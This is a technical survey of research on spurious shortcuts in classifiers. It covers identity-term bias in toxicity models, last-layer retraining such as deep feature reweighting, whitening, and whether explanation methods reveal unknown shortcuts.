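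Developers usually check a debiased classifier by comparing its errors across groups. A classifier that has learned a reversed shortcut, treating a group's name as evidence against toxicity, can pass this check, most easily if the check uses the overall error rate. Suppose 900 of 1,000 comments about a group are harmless and 100 are toxic. A model that flags 36 harmless comments and misses 20 toxic ones makes 56 errors. A model with the reversed shortcut might flag 6 harmless comments and miss 50 toxic ones, which is also 56 errors.

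Comparing false positives and false negatives separately would catch that case, but not every case. Write a comment's score as

$$s(x) = c(x) + w\,m(x)$$

where m(x) is 1 if the comment contains the identity term and 0 otherwise, w is the effect of the term, and c(x) is the contribution of everything else. Suppose that comments containing the term also tend to contain harsher language, so that c(x) is one point higher for both the harmless and the toxic ones. If w is −1, the two effects cancel. Comments with and without the term then have the same scores, the same false positive and false negative rates at every cut-off, and the same AUCs. Yet adding the term to a sentence still lowers its score by a full point.

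Training for equal error rates can even create the reversed shortcut, because w = −1 is the value that makes the groups' error rates equal. Only a test that changes the word and keeps the rest of the comment the same can measure w, so the insertion experiment was a good idea despite its flaws.

Surana's results show how ambiguous the group measures can be. One of the models was trained with the same total weight on each combination of identity and label, with a cap for very rare combinations. The table compares it with ordinary training for the four identities that had enough toxic comments to measure BNSP AUC, which is low when a model misses abuse of a group. The error gap is the group's error rate minus the error rate for comments that mention no identity, in percentage points.

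| Identity | BPSN AUC, ordinary | BPSN AUC, reweighted | BNSP AUC, ordinary | BNSP AUC, reweighted | Error gap, ordinary | Error gap, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian | 0.912 | 0.972 | 0.951 | 0.831 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| White | 0.780 | 0.884 | 0.948 | 0.830 | 19.9 | 21.7 |
| Female | 0.880 | 0.940 | 0.954 | 0.852 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| Male | 0.865 | 0.925 | 0.964 | 0.857 | 5.1 | 5.9 |

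For Christians, the error gap fell by more than half, so the reweighted model is fairer by that measure. But a toxic comment about Christians now scored below a harmless background comment about 17% of the time, up from 5%. A reversed shortcut (negative w) could explain this. It could also happen if the model had stopped using the mention of Christians (w of zero) and toxic comments about them are milder than other toxic comments (low c(x)). Surana didn't insert words, so we can't tell from these results which explanation is right.

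An improved average can also hide bad individual errors. For harmless comments about gay and lesbian people, reweighting lowered the mean toxicity score from 0.167 to 0.076, but the share that scored above 0.99 rose from zero to 4.3%. A website that automatically deletes only comments scoring that high would have started deleting some of these after reweighting.

### Methods that aim to remove the reliance

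Deleting identity terms is the obvious remedy, but whether it works depends on where they are deleted. *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (Kennedy, Jin and colleagues, 2020) removed 25 such terms from both the training and test posts. Inserting "muslim" into a post then has no effect, because the word is removed before the model receives the text. But this also hides the target of "I hate all Muslims" from the model.

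Panda, Kobren and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Just Clean It, Proxy Clean It*, masked identity terms only in the training comments and found that this hardly helped. They used Dixon's Wikipedia data and a version of Dixon's templates. Ordinary BERT flagged practically every harmless template sentence containing "gay" or "homosexual" as toxic. Its false positive rate, averaged over all identity terms, was 7.3%, compared with 7.7% when the terms were masked in training.

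Their explanation is that BERT has already learned from its general training which words belong together. If it then learns that "homophobia" and anti-gay slurs appear in toxic comments, some of this carries over to "gay", even if the word never appears in the toxicity data. They therefore also masked these related words, called proxies, which they found by measuring how often a word w occurs together with an identity term a:

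$$\text{nPMI}(w;a) = \frac{\log \dfrac{p(w,a)}{p(w)\,p(a)}}{-\log p(w,a)}$$

The value is 1 if the two words always occur together, 0 if they are independent, and −1 if they never occur together. Their method, D-BIAS, masks every word whose highest value with any identity term is above a cut-off. It reduced the average false positive rate on the templates to 1.8%. Masking 30% of words at random left it at 7.7%, so the choice of words mattered. For "gay", the rate fell from about 100% to 38% in the paper's text, but to about 18% in its figure.

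In exchange, D-BIAS misses more abuse. If half of each term's template sentences are toxic, as in Dixon's original set, the share of toxic sentences missed rose from about 9% to about 12%, based on the published accuracies. On real comments, false positives fell from 3.6% to 1.7%, but average accuracy across the groups also fell, from 90.7% to 89.8%. A likely cause is that the words most closely associated with "gay" include slurs, "sucks" and "die", so the method hides some of the abuse itself from the model. Panda and colleagues concentrate on false positives, so a model with a reversed shortcut would score well on their main measure.

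Kennedy and colleagues also tried penalising the model for relying on identity terms, which it still receives. To measure the importance φ of a word w, they mask the word and record how much the hate score s falls. They average this over versions of the post in which a language model has replaced the neighbouring words. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} + \alpha \sum_{w \in S} \phi(w)^2, \qquad \phi(w) = \mathbb{E}\left[s(x) - s(x \setminus w)\right]$$

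where S contains the identity terms in the post and α sets the strength of the penalty. Because φ is squared, a term that lowers the score by half a point costs as much as one that raises it by half a point. The penalty therefore works against a reversed shortcut as well as the original one. And because it applies to the word's average effect over many contexts, the model can still learn that the word matters in combination with others.

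They trained BERT on posts from Gab, a social network with a lot of hate speech. They then tested for false positives on 12,500 New York Times articles that contain identity terms and presumably no hate speech outside quotations. The figures are percentages averaged over ten runs.

| Training | F1 on Gab | Hateful Gab posts found | Articles correctly left unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 67.9 | 66.8 | 77.8 |
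| Identity terms removed | 63.4 | 60.1 | 89.8 |
| Weak penalty (α = 0.1) | 69.5 | 69.0 | 83.2 |
| Strong penalty (α = 1) | 66.7 | 69.4 | 90.1 |

The strong penalty cut false positives about as much as deleting the terms did, and the model found more of the hate speech. The nine-point gap in hateful posts found is probably real, but differences of a few points are within the variation between runs. On a second dataset, from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, ordinary BERT already left 92.3% of the articles unflagged, and the strong penalty raised this to 95.4%.

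The penalty covers only the words on the list, so the model has to rely on something else. After training with it, "muslim" had dropped 1,855 places in the ranking of words by importance, while "poisoned" and "blamed", which are plausible signs of hate speech, had risen into the top 20. But "stayed" had also risen, by 5,606 places, and it looks like a new spurious cue.

TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, offers a related method called counterfactual logit pairing. It penalises the difference between a comment's score and that of a copy with the identity term changed or removed. Its tutorial evaluates the result by flip rate, the share of comments whose classification differs from the copy's. This is close to what Wong and colleagues measured, and it counts flips in both directions.

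Zhao, Zhang and Hopfgartner (2021), in *SS-BERT*, object to making models disregard identity terms. They argue that these terms can be essential evidence, and that the important distinction is whether the comment is factual or expresses an opinion. BERT wrongly flagged "men and women are segregated in mosques", which a standard tool rates as completely factual. Telling BERT this rating and whether the comment contains an identity term improved F1 by up to 2.4% over ordinary BERT and 1.9% over Kennedy's penalty. It could also introduce a new shortcut, since "I'm proud to be gay" is subjective and harmless, and a racist claim can sound factual.

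Filtering the training data has had disappointing results. Researchers removed the tweets most likely to cause a classifier to learn the unwanted associations. This weakened the associations in the data, but the retrained classifiers still learned them. Dialect was especially difficult because it is spread over many words and no list of terms captures it.

Recent work mostly reports worst-group accuracy on CivilComments. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) raises it from 57.1% to 79.5% by transforming the deep features and training a new classifier on balanced samples, while average accuracy falls from 92.3% to 87.2%. Worst-group accuracy doesn't measure how much the model still relies on identity terms, or whether those terms shift its predictions toward toxic or non-toxic.

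An experiment by Ravuru and Srivastava shows how misleading the score can be. They found ten surface patterns associated with toxicity in CivilComments, six of which contain identity terms. By editing comments, they confirmed that ordinarily trained BERT and RoBERTa rely on these patterns. In a stricter test that edited out one pattern at a time, one of the ten failed on BERT, so they kept only the other nine for that model. They then used product of experts, which trains a small model on the suspected cues alone and pushes the main model to learn what those cues can't explain. For comparison, they repeated this with the ten words that simple word statistics pick out, all of them insults.

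Discounting the nine identity patterns instead of the insults made BERT more accurate on harmless comments about each of the eight identities and less accurate on toxic ones. Discounting insults gave the higher worst-group accuracy, 69.3% compared with 66.0%, even though insults, unlike mentions of identity, are part of what makes a comment toxic.

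## Retraining the last layer, from 2022

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that their Waterbirds networks could recognise the birds well, but the last layer gave the background too much weight. Researchers had often assumed that a network with a shortcut had failed to learn the core feature properly, which is why methods such as group DRO change how the whole network trains. For Waterbirds, that assumption was largely wrong.

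### Birds without backgrounds

Kirichenko et al. trained a ResNet-50 with ERM on each of four versions of Waterbirds, starting from ImageNet-pretrained weights, as most work on this dataset does. They then tested each network on the normal test images and on the same birds on a plain grey background. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Training images | Normal test images | Birds on grey |
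|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird 50% of the time | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background always matches | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

A network trained only on images of waterbirds on water and landbirds on land misclassified most images in the group on which it was least accurate. But when the background was removed, it recognised the birds almost as well as a network trained on data where the background carried no information about the type of bird.

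A network can represent the type of bird correctly and still misclassify the image, as in this small example. Let b be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let c be +1 for a water background and −1 for a land background. The decision layer computes a score and predicts "waterbird" if it is positive.

| Image | Score b + 1.5c | Score b + 0.5c |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 2.5 | 1.5 |
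| Waterbird on land | −0.5 (wrong) | 0.5 |
| Landbird on water | 0.5 (wrong) | −0.5 |
| Landbird on land | −2.5 | −1.5 |

With a weight of 1.5 on the background, the last layer misclassifies both minority groups. Lowering that weight to 0.5 corrects both without changing the features. On a grey background, c = 0, so only the bird contributes and even the faulty layer classifies it correctly.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network's score for a normal image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird on a grey background and for the background alone. They also trained networks to classify the background, with the bird as the spurious cue. When the two were 95% correlated, worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on normal images and 93.1% on backgrounds without birds, so a network can also learn the background well while relying too much on the bird.

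The network trained only on grey images could not learn a link between scenery and birds, but its worst-group accuracy on normal images was only 75.2%, about the same as with the 95% correlation. Unfamiliar scenery can evidently confuse a network that has no shortcut, but the 38.4% is much harder to explain that way.

### Deep feature reweighting

If the weights are at fault, the obvious repair is to replace them. Kirichenko and colleagues call their method deep feature reweighting (DFR):

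1. Train a network with ERM on the ordinary, unbalanced training set, then discard its decision layer.
2. Compute the deep features of held-out examples that the network did not train on, and standardise them.
3. Keep all held-out examples from the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each other group.
4. Fit a new decision layer to this balanced set by logistic regression, with an L1 penalty on the weights.
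5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random draws, and average the ten sets of weights.

On Waterbirds, the held-out examples come from the validation set, and each fit uses about 500 of them. The only setting to tune is the penalty strength. The researchers chose it by fitting on half of the validation set and measuring worst-group accuracy on the other half. They then refitted on the whole set.

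Unlike the refitted sparse layers that hardly helped on TravelingBirds, the new layer in DFR learns from data in which the cue is useless.

The table compares DFR with three other methods. All figures are percentages, and the averages weight each group by its share of the training data.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CivilComments, worst group | CivilComments, average |
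|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9 | 98.1 | 55.6 | 92.1 |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7 | 93.3 | 69.3 | 91.1 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 93.5 | 69.9 | 88.9 |
| DFR | 92.9 | 94.2 | 70.1 | 87.2 |

DFR matches group DRO without using group labels for the training set, but it fits weights to validation examples that the other methods use only for tuning. Average accuracy falls by 3.9 points on Waterbirds and 4.9 on CivilComments. Some loss is expected when a model relies less on the background, because that cue is usually right.

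The gain on CivilComments may come mainly from flagging more comments as toxic rather than from weakening the shortcut. Only 11% of the training comments are toxic, but balancing the groups raises the toxic share to about half. A decision layer fitted to the balanced data will flag more comments even if it uses identity terms as before. This alone would raise accuracy on toxic comments and, because most comments are harmless, lower average accuracy. Measuring how much inserted identity terms change the predictions before and after retraining would help to separate the two explanations, but Kirichenko and colleagues report only accuracies for this dataset.

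The new layer also works better when it is trained on examples the network has never seen. When the researchers took the balanced set from the training data instead, worst-group accuracy on CivilComments was only 58.0%. They attribute this to the network having already fitted those examples, which makes their deep features differ from those of new examples in the same group. In another experiment, they kept the minority groups out of the network's training and used them only to train the new layer. Retraining the layer then raised worst-group accuracy from 8.4% to 66.5% on CivilComments and from 31.9% to 89.9% on Waterbirds.

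So a network can learn usable features without any minority examples, but its last layer needs some. This probably explains why retraining that layer did so badly when Roder and Schweighofer removed all minority images.

### What the L1 penalty contributes

DFR's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 92.9% with the penalty and 87.7% without it. Balanced data therefore accounts for about 13 of the 18 points gained over ERM, and the penalty for the other five. Kirichenko and colleagues used the penalty because the deep features outnumber the balanced images about four to one, so logistic regression can fit the images using chance patterns.

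The penalty uses no information about backgrounds, though, so it may drop a feature that responds to water, one that responds to nothing relevant, or a bird feature that duplicates another. Finding out which would require inspecting the features.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) came closest to such an inspection in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They applied DFR to Waterbirds and to ISIC, a collection of skin photographs for telling malignant from benign lesions. Nearly half the benign images show coloured patches stuck to the patient's skin, and none of the malignant ones do. On average, DFR set 65% of the weights to zero on Waterbirds and 96% on ISIC. That left roughly 700 features on Waterbirds, far too many to inspect one by one, and about 80 on ISIC.

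Le and colleagues then used heatmaps to see where in the skin images individual features were active. Some features that DFR had dropped responded mainly to patches, or to irrelevant things such as the edges of the image. Some that it had kept responded only to the lesion, but others it had kept responded to the lesion when there was no patch and switched to the patch when there was one.

These are selected examples from skin images only, with no count of how many features belong to each kind. Nobody seems to have shown that the features DFR drops on Waterbirds are mostly background features. Le and colleagues also warn that the heatmaps may be inaccurate.

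### How much of the shortcut remains

Le and colleagues conclude that retrained models remain susceptible to the spurious cue. For some benign images with patches, the heatmap for the whole prediction still highlighted the patch after retraining, though less than the lesion. To measure accuracy on the missing group, malignant images with patches, they pasted patches onto 60 malignant images in the validation set and 479 in the test set. The table shows accuracy on ISIC in percent.

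| Group | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

They report that the worst group improved from 64.4% to 85.8%, but they define the worst group as the one where ERM did worst. The usual definition takes each method's own worst group, which for DFR is benign lesions without patches, so by that definition the improvement is from 64.4% to 77.7%.

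The pasted patches make these results hard to interpret. Pasting patches onto malignant images did not lower the ERM network's accuracy, as it should have if the network treated patches as a sign of a benign lesion. After retraining, accuracy was much higher with a patch than without one for both classes. This may be because pasted patches look different from real ones. All the patched malignant images used for retraining had pasted patches, so the new layer could have learned a new shortcut, that a pasted patch means "malignant".

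There is better evidence from images whose core and spurious parts can be exchanged cleanly. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, used Dominoes, in which each image joins a photograph of an object, which determines the label, to a handwritten digit, which is the spurious cue. They replaced one part at a time with the same part of another image and measured how much the model's output changed. If E_core is the change from replacing the photograph and E_spu the change from replacing the digit, the share of the effect that comes from the core feature is

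$$\text{core share} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{E_{\text{core}}}{E_{\text{core}} + E_{\text{spu}}}\right]$$

In the two-feature example above, flipping the bird changes the score by 2. Flipping the background changes it by 3 with the faulty weights and by 1 with the corrected ones, so the core share rises from 40% to 67%. The corrected model classifies all four groups perfectly, yet a third of the effect still comes from the background. A model can therefore have perfect worst-group accuracy and still rely considerably on the cue, as long as the core feature outweighs it.

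On Dominoes, the core share was 69.9% for ERM and 81.6% for DFR, compared with 95.6% for a network trained on data without the spurious correlation. Chew and Wang attribute the remaining reliance to the averaging step just before the decision layer. A convolutional network computes each feature at many locations in the image, then averages the results. At a single location, a feature usually responded to either the photograph or the digit, but the average mixed the two. Reweighting can't separate the two signals unless other features contain them in different proportions. The mixed features in the skin images may have arisen in the same way.

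Their remedy replaces the plain average with a weighted one, and the network learns the weights from the balanced data along with the new decision layer. This raised the core share on Dominoes to 95.2%. It helped much less on Waterbirds, where a small network without pretraining reached 74.6% accuracy on the minority groups, compared with 73.3% with DFR. The method did no better than DFR when the core and spurious features occupied the same pixels, as with coloured digits.

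Kirichenko and colleagues claimed that retraining the last layer greatly reduces a model's reliance on the background, but not that it eliminates it, and their tests on ImageNet photographs support this claim. They retrained the decision layer on objects pasted onto random backgrounds. Changing the background altered 12.5% of predictions with an ordinary decision layer and 7.6% with the retrained one.

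Retraining the last layer helped less with texture, a cue that pervades the whole image. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to judge objects by texture rather than shape. On images where the two conflict, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on pictures with the original textures removed raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on the same pictures raised it to 81.4%.

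### The role of pretraining

The bird features in these networks may come entirely from ImageNet pretraining. When Kirichenko and colleagues applied DFR to a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet, worst-group accuracy was 88.7%. When they instead trained the network on Waterbirds from random weights, worst-group accuracy was 6.9% with ERM and 53.9% with DFR. The Waterbirds training set is apparently too small for the network to learn good bird features.

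Networks trained from random weights give better evidence than the Waterbirds result that a network learns the core feature despite the spurious correlation, and citing Waterbirds as proof of this is misleading. On CelebA, which is much larger than Waterbirds, DFR raised the worst-group accuracy of such a network from 39.8% to 85.0%. On coloured digits whose colour matched the label 99.5% of the time, worst-group accuracy was 0% with ERM and 80.4% with DFR. But in a version of Dominoes where the digit always predicted whether the photograph showed a car or a truck, the deep features contained much less usable information about the photograph.

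In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) used DFR to compare the features that different training methods produce. If group DRO taught a network better features for recognising birds, its advantage over ERM should remain after both networks get a new last layer. On Waterbirds, retraining the last layer raised ERM's worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1%, while group DRO's went from 90.6% to 90.0%. Across all the datasets they tested, including CivilComments, no specialised training method kept an advantage of more than one or two points. DFR also did not improve the best group DRO models, which suggests that their last layers were already close to optimal. Group DRO seems to work mostly by improving the last layer, even though it trains the whole network.

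The choice of network mattered more. ConvNext Large, a newer convolutional network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, reached 94.0% without training on Waterbirds and 94.3% with it. A variant with additional ImageNet training reached 97.2% after training on Waterbirds, well above the scores that specialised methods get with ResNet-50. The larger ImageNet includes many of the Waterbirds species as classes, so these networks had already been trained to recognise them. Izmailov and colleagues therefore warn against using Waterbirds as the main measure of how well a method learns features.

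They also trained linear classifiers to predict the *background* from the deep features of networks trained on Waterbirds, and worst-group accuracy was about 91%. DFR leaves the deep features unchanged, so the background remains just as easy to detect after retraining.

### Doing without group labels

DFR needs a group label for every example in the balanced set. Some researchers had reported that retraining the last layer helps even without group labels, on held-out data as unbalanced as the training set. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) initially suspected that this was because of how networks represent examples they haven't trained on, but their experiments did not support this explanation.

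They then varied the size of the minority groups relative to the majority groups, from 5% to 100%, separately in the training set and the held-out set. Retraining gave substantial gains only when the held-out set was better balanced. A retrained model did about as well as a network trained throughout on data with the same balance as the held-out set, and the two sets of scores correlated above 0.9 on both Waterbirds and CivilComments. Retraining the last layer thus provides the benefit of balanced data with little computation, but has no special ability to remove shortcuts.

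According to Hill and colleagues, methods that seem to work without group labels balance the groups indirectly. One such method, automatic feature reweighting, gives each held-out example a weight proportional to

$$\exp(-\gamma\, \hat{p}_i)$$

where p̂ᵢ is the probability that the original network gave to the correct label, and γ sets the strength of the effect. The formula also includes a correction for class size. If γ is 4, an example to which the network gave a probability of 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one at 0.9. Many of the examples that the network gets wrong are in the minority groups, so the weights make the data more balanced. Another method had reported gains on Waterbirds from balancing only the two kinds of bird, but it used the validation set, where the backgrounds are already balanced.

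Other recent work tries to get more out of a few group labels. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* fits the decision layer to one set of held-out examples and uses a separate group-labelled set to adjust how much each of those examples counts, so that accuracy on the worst group improves. Worst-group accuracy was 92.9% on Waterbirds, the same as DFR, and 71.7% on CivilComments, 1.6 points higher than DFR. When the researchers gave 40% of the weighted examples the wrong class, worst-group accuracy fell only slightly, because most mislabelled minority examples ended up with a weight near zero.

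Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, change the features instead of the data. They start from the common L2 penalty on squared weights. Suppose 100 standardised features all respond to water in the same way and only one responds to the bird. Weights of 0.01 on the water features together affect the score as much as a weight of 1 on the bird feature. But the L2 penalty is 100 × 0.01², or 0.01, for the water features and 1 for the bird feature, so using water incurs a hundredth of the penalty. An L1 penalty would be 1 in both cases, which may be another reason why it suits DFR.

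Whitening transforms the features so that they are uncorrelated and all have the same variance. The 100 copies then count as a single feature, and the water loses its advantage. Holstege and colleagues tested this on 1,000 artificial examples in which the cue matched the label 90% of the time and had a much larger scale than the core feature. Whitening gave nearly perfect worst-group accuracy as long as there were fewer irrelevant features than examples. They also report gains on standard benchmarks, both from whitening alone and from combining it with existing methods such as DFR.

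Whitening requires no group labels and no knowledge of the spurious cue, but it helps only if that cue varies more across the features than the core feature does. If the core feature varies more, whitening removes the core feature's advantage. The user also can't tell from whitening alone which cue the model now relies on less.

DFR doesn't identify shortcuts either, because someone has to name the shortcut before they can balance the data. A set of comments balanced for identity terms may still contain a correlation between toxicity and dialect, which the retrained last layer can then use.

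## Finding a shortcut that the user does not know, from 2022

Researchers have to know which cue to suspect before they can balance groups or compute worst-group accuracy. Demonstrations of explanation tools have usually involved a known cue too. In a well-known example, the tool LIME highlighted the snow that a classifier relied on to identify wolves. That explanation will convince anyone who already suspects the snow, but a user who has never thought about snow may just see a wolf outdoors.

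In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Julius Adebayo and colleagues planted shortcuts in image classifiers and tested whether explanations reveal them to people who don't know what to look for.

### Planted signals and verified reliance

The researchers used hand X-rays sorted into five stages of bone development, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added one of three signals (a hospital tag, vertical stripes, or a blurred background) to the training images of one class, such as the hand X-rays of children just before puberty.

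To check that a model had learned the shortcut, they took images that it did not assign to the chosen class j, added the signal, and counted how often the prediction changed to j:

$$\text{spurious score} = \Pr\left[f(x \text{ with signal}) = j \mid f(x) \neq j\right]$$

In the study, a model counted as spurious if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three signals. The score measures reliance directly because it comes from changing the image. The study compares only these two extremes, but networks trained on Waterbirds usually rely on both the background and the bird.

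Adebayo and colleagues then tested three kinds of explanation:

- Feature attribution produces a heatmap over the image. All four methods they tested start from the gradient, which measures how much the class score changes when a pixel changes slightly.
- Concept activation, in a version called TCAV, measures how much the class score depends on a concept that the user chooses. The user supplies example images, and a linear classifier finds the direction v that separates them from other images in the network's activations h. The method then computes ∇ₕs·v, the rate at which the score s changes along that direction. At the decision layer, this is the product w·v of the layer's weights and the concept's direction.
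- Training-point ranking estimates which training images had the most influence on the model's loss for a given image.

### True and false alarms

The researchers scored heatmaps with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. As a rule of thumb, they treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high. The table shows results for the hospital tag with two of the four heatmap methods. The ideal map highlights only the tag.

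| Heatmaps compared | Hands, gradient | Hands, guided backprop | Dogs, gradient | Dogs, guided backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious model on tagged images, and the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Normal model on tagged images, and the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Both models on tagged images | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Both models on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.64 |

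The first row is the usual test with a known cue, and the methods do reasonably well. The second row shows the false alarms, where heatmaps highlight the tag even though the model ignores it. On dogs, the normal model's gradient heatmap was closer to the ideal map than the spurious model's was. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a model uses it. Guided backprop had the highest scores in the first row, but earlier research had shown that methods of its type depend little on a network's upper layers, so it may highlight a conspicuous tag in almost any model.

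The last row simulates a user who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at ordinary images. If the two models' heatmaps are similar on those images, nothing will alert the user. Guided backprop's heatmaps were similar. The other three methods' heatmaps did differ, with similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42 across the three datasets. Adebayo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that these methods don't reveal an unknown signal. That is plausible, since a user usually has only one model and can't compare it with a normal one, but the results don't establish it. The study doesn't report how much the heatmaps of two normal models differ, so we can't tell whether the shortcut caused the low similarity.

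None of the four heatmap methods reliably showed that the model was using the background blur, even when the researchers knew what to look for. A heatmap shows where in an image a model is sensitive, so a highlighted background could mean that the model is using the blur or something else there.

When the researchers tested for each shortcut, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. It gave no false alarms on normal models. When the researchers tested only six regions of the hand that radiologists examine, the scores didn't differ significantly between spurious and normal models, although a test on so few concepts could miss a real difference. TCAV is useful for confirming a shortcut, but only if the user already suspects it.

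Training-point ranking could even be reassuring. For a tagged image, the training images that most influenced a spurious model included more tagged ones. The tagged training images all belong to one class, so a user who looks up a tagged hand from that class sees a list of matching examples. Unless the user notices the tags, the model appears to have learned the right thing.

### What users did without a hint

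Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told one randomly chosen group, but not the other, about possible spurious signals. The table shows median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
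|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both the hint and TCAV rejected the spurious model. Even without the hint, people with heatmaps or TCAV rated it one point lower than the normal model, but their median rating of 3 would not stop anyone from deploying it. People who saw only predictions, also without the hint, rated the two models equally.

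### Information that people cannot see

A user may fail to find a shortcut because the explanation contains no trace of it, or because the user cannot recognise the trace. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) separated these causes by replacing the user with a trained classifier. The classifier receives one explanation and predicts whether the model it explains is spurious.

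They used dSprites and 3dshapes, two datasets of simple computer-generated shapes, and added a small square, a stripe or random noise as the spurious signal. For each signal, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models from different random starting weights. They then trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations from the remaining 30. The score is the classifier's accuracy, so 50% is no better than guessing.

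The idea has a basis in information theory. If P and Q are the distributions of explanations from spurious and normal models, a perfect classifier's average loss, measured in bits, is

$$\ell_{\min} = 1 - D_{\text{JS}}(P, Q)$$

where the Jensen–Shannon divergence D_JS is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Real classifiers were rarely good enough for their loss to be a reliable estimate of this quantity, so Cardozo and colleagues used accuracy instead. The table shows it in percent. The last column covers only images that lack the signal and belong to a class the signal had nothing to do with.

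| Data and signal | Heatmaps | Influential images | Concepts | Heatmaps, unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 79.9 | 88.7 | 71.5 | 59.0 |
| dSprites, stripe | 83.1 | 88.1 | 70.7 | 68.9 |
| dSprites, noise | 71.7 | 79.5 | 74.4 | 61.0 |
| 3dshapes, square | 100.0 | 67.5 | 59.5 | 100.0 |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 99.6 | 86.7 | 72.0 | 99.7 |
| 3dshapes, noise | 98.7 | 70.3 | 56.9 | 98.4 |

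All three kinds of explanation contained information about the shortcut. On 3dshapes, the classifier almost always identified a spurious model from the heatmap of an unrelated image, even though people could see nothing unusual in the heatmap.

This rebuts the idea that explanations are uninformative when the signal is absent from the image, but it doesn't show that anyone can use them to find an unknown shortcut. The classifier had learned from 140 models that the researchers had already labelled as spurious or normal, and the spurious ones all had the same signal as the models in the test. A user with a single suspicious model has no such labelled set, and Cardozo and colleagues don't report whether a classifier trained on stripes would recognise a model that relies on squares. The classifier may also have detected a side effect of training on altered images rather than reliance on the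 signal.

Cardozo and colleagues also object to the similarity scores. In an artificial test, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 against the ideal map, close to a perfect method's 1.000. Adebayo and colleagues had found that two noise images score almost zero, so the score evidently depends on the images and how researchers compute it. The scores in the first table are therefore better for comparing models under one method than as absolute measures. The user study doesn't depend on these scores.

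### Searching for images that break the pattern

Later methods search automatically and give the user something recognisable, such as a set of pictures or a list of words. *FACTS* (Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) searches for groups of images in which a spurious correlation does not hold, without needing labels for the cue. An ordinary network helps little in finding these groups because it memorises the exceptions. On a version of the NICO++ photographs in which context and class agree 95% of the time, its training accuracy was almost the same on images where they agree and images where they don't.

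FACTS therefore begins by making the problem worse. It trains a network with very strong weight decay, so that the network can learn only a simple rule. For Sagawa and colleagues, this effect of strong weight decay on ERM had been an obstacle. To choose the strength λ, FACTS measures how much the probability of the correct label varies within each class and averages over the classes:

$$\sigma(\lambda) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K} \text{Var}_{x \in c}\left[\,p_\lambda(c \mid x)\,\right]$$

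A network that uses only the background gives waterbirds on water a probability near 1 and waterbirds on land a probability near 0. With 95% of waterbirds on water, the variance of these probabilities is about 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.048. A network that gives every waterbird roughly the same probability has a variance near zero. FACTS picks the λ with the highest average variance. On NICO++, the resulting network was 23 percentage points more accurate on matching training images than on mismatched ones.

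The second step sorts the images of each class into 36 clusters, grouping images that have similar scores from the biased network and similar CLIP representations. The user sees the top images from the clusters with the lowest accuracy, and a captioning model can suggest names for these clusters, such as "bird: water".

The true minority groups in Waterbirds are known, so the clusters can be checked against them. For each group, the evaluation takes the best-matching cluster and counts how many of that cluster's top ten images belong to the group.

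| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | NICO++ (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure Directions | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.19 |
| Domino | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| FACTS | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.62 |

Domino, an earlier method that clusters images using the errors of an ordinary network, also gets a perfect score on Waterbirds. The benchmark is too easy to show a difference between Domino and FACTS, because it has one conspicuous cue with two values and Yenamandra and colleagues fit the clusters on the balanced validation set. FACTS is clearly better on NICO++, which has five minority groups per class.

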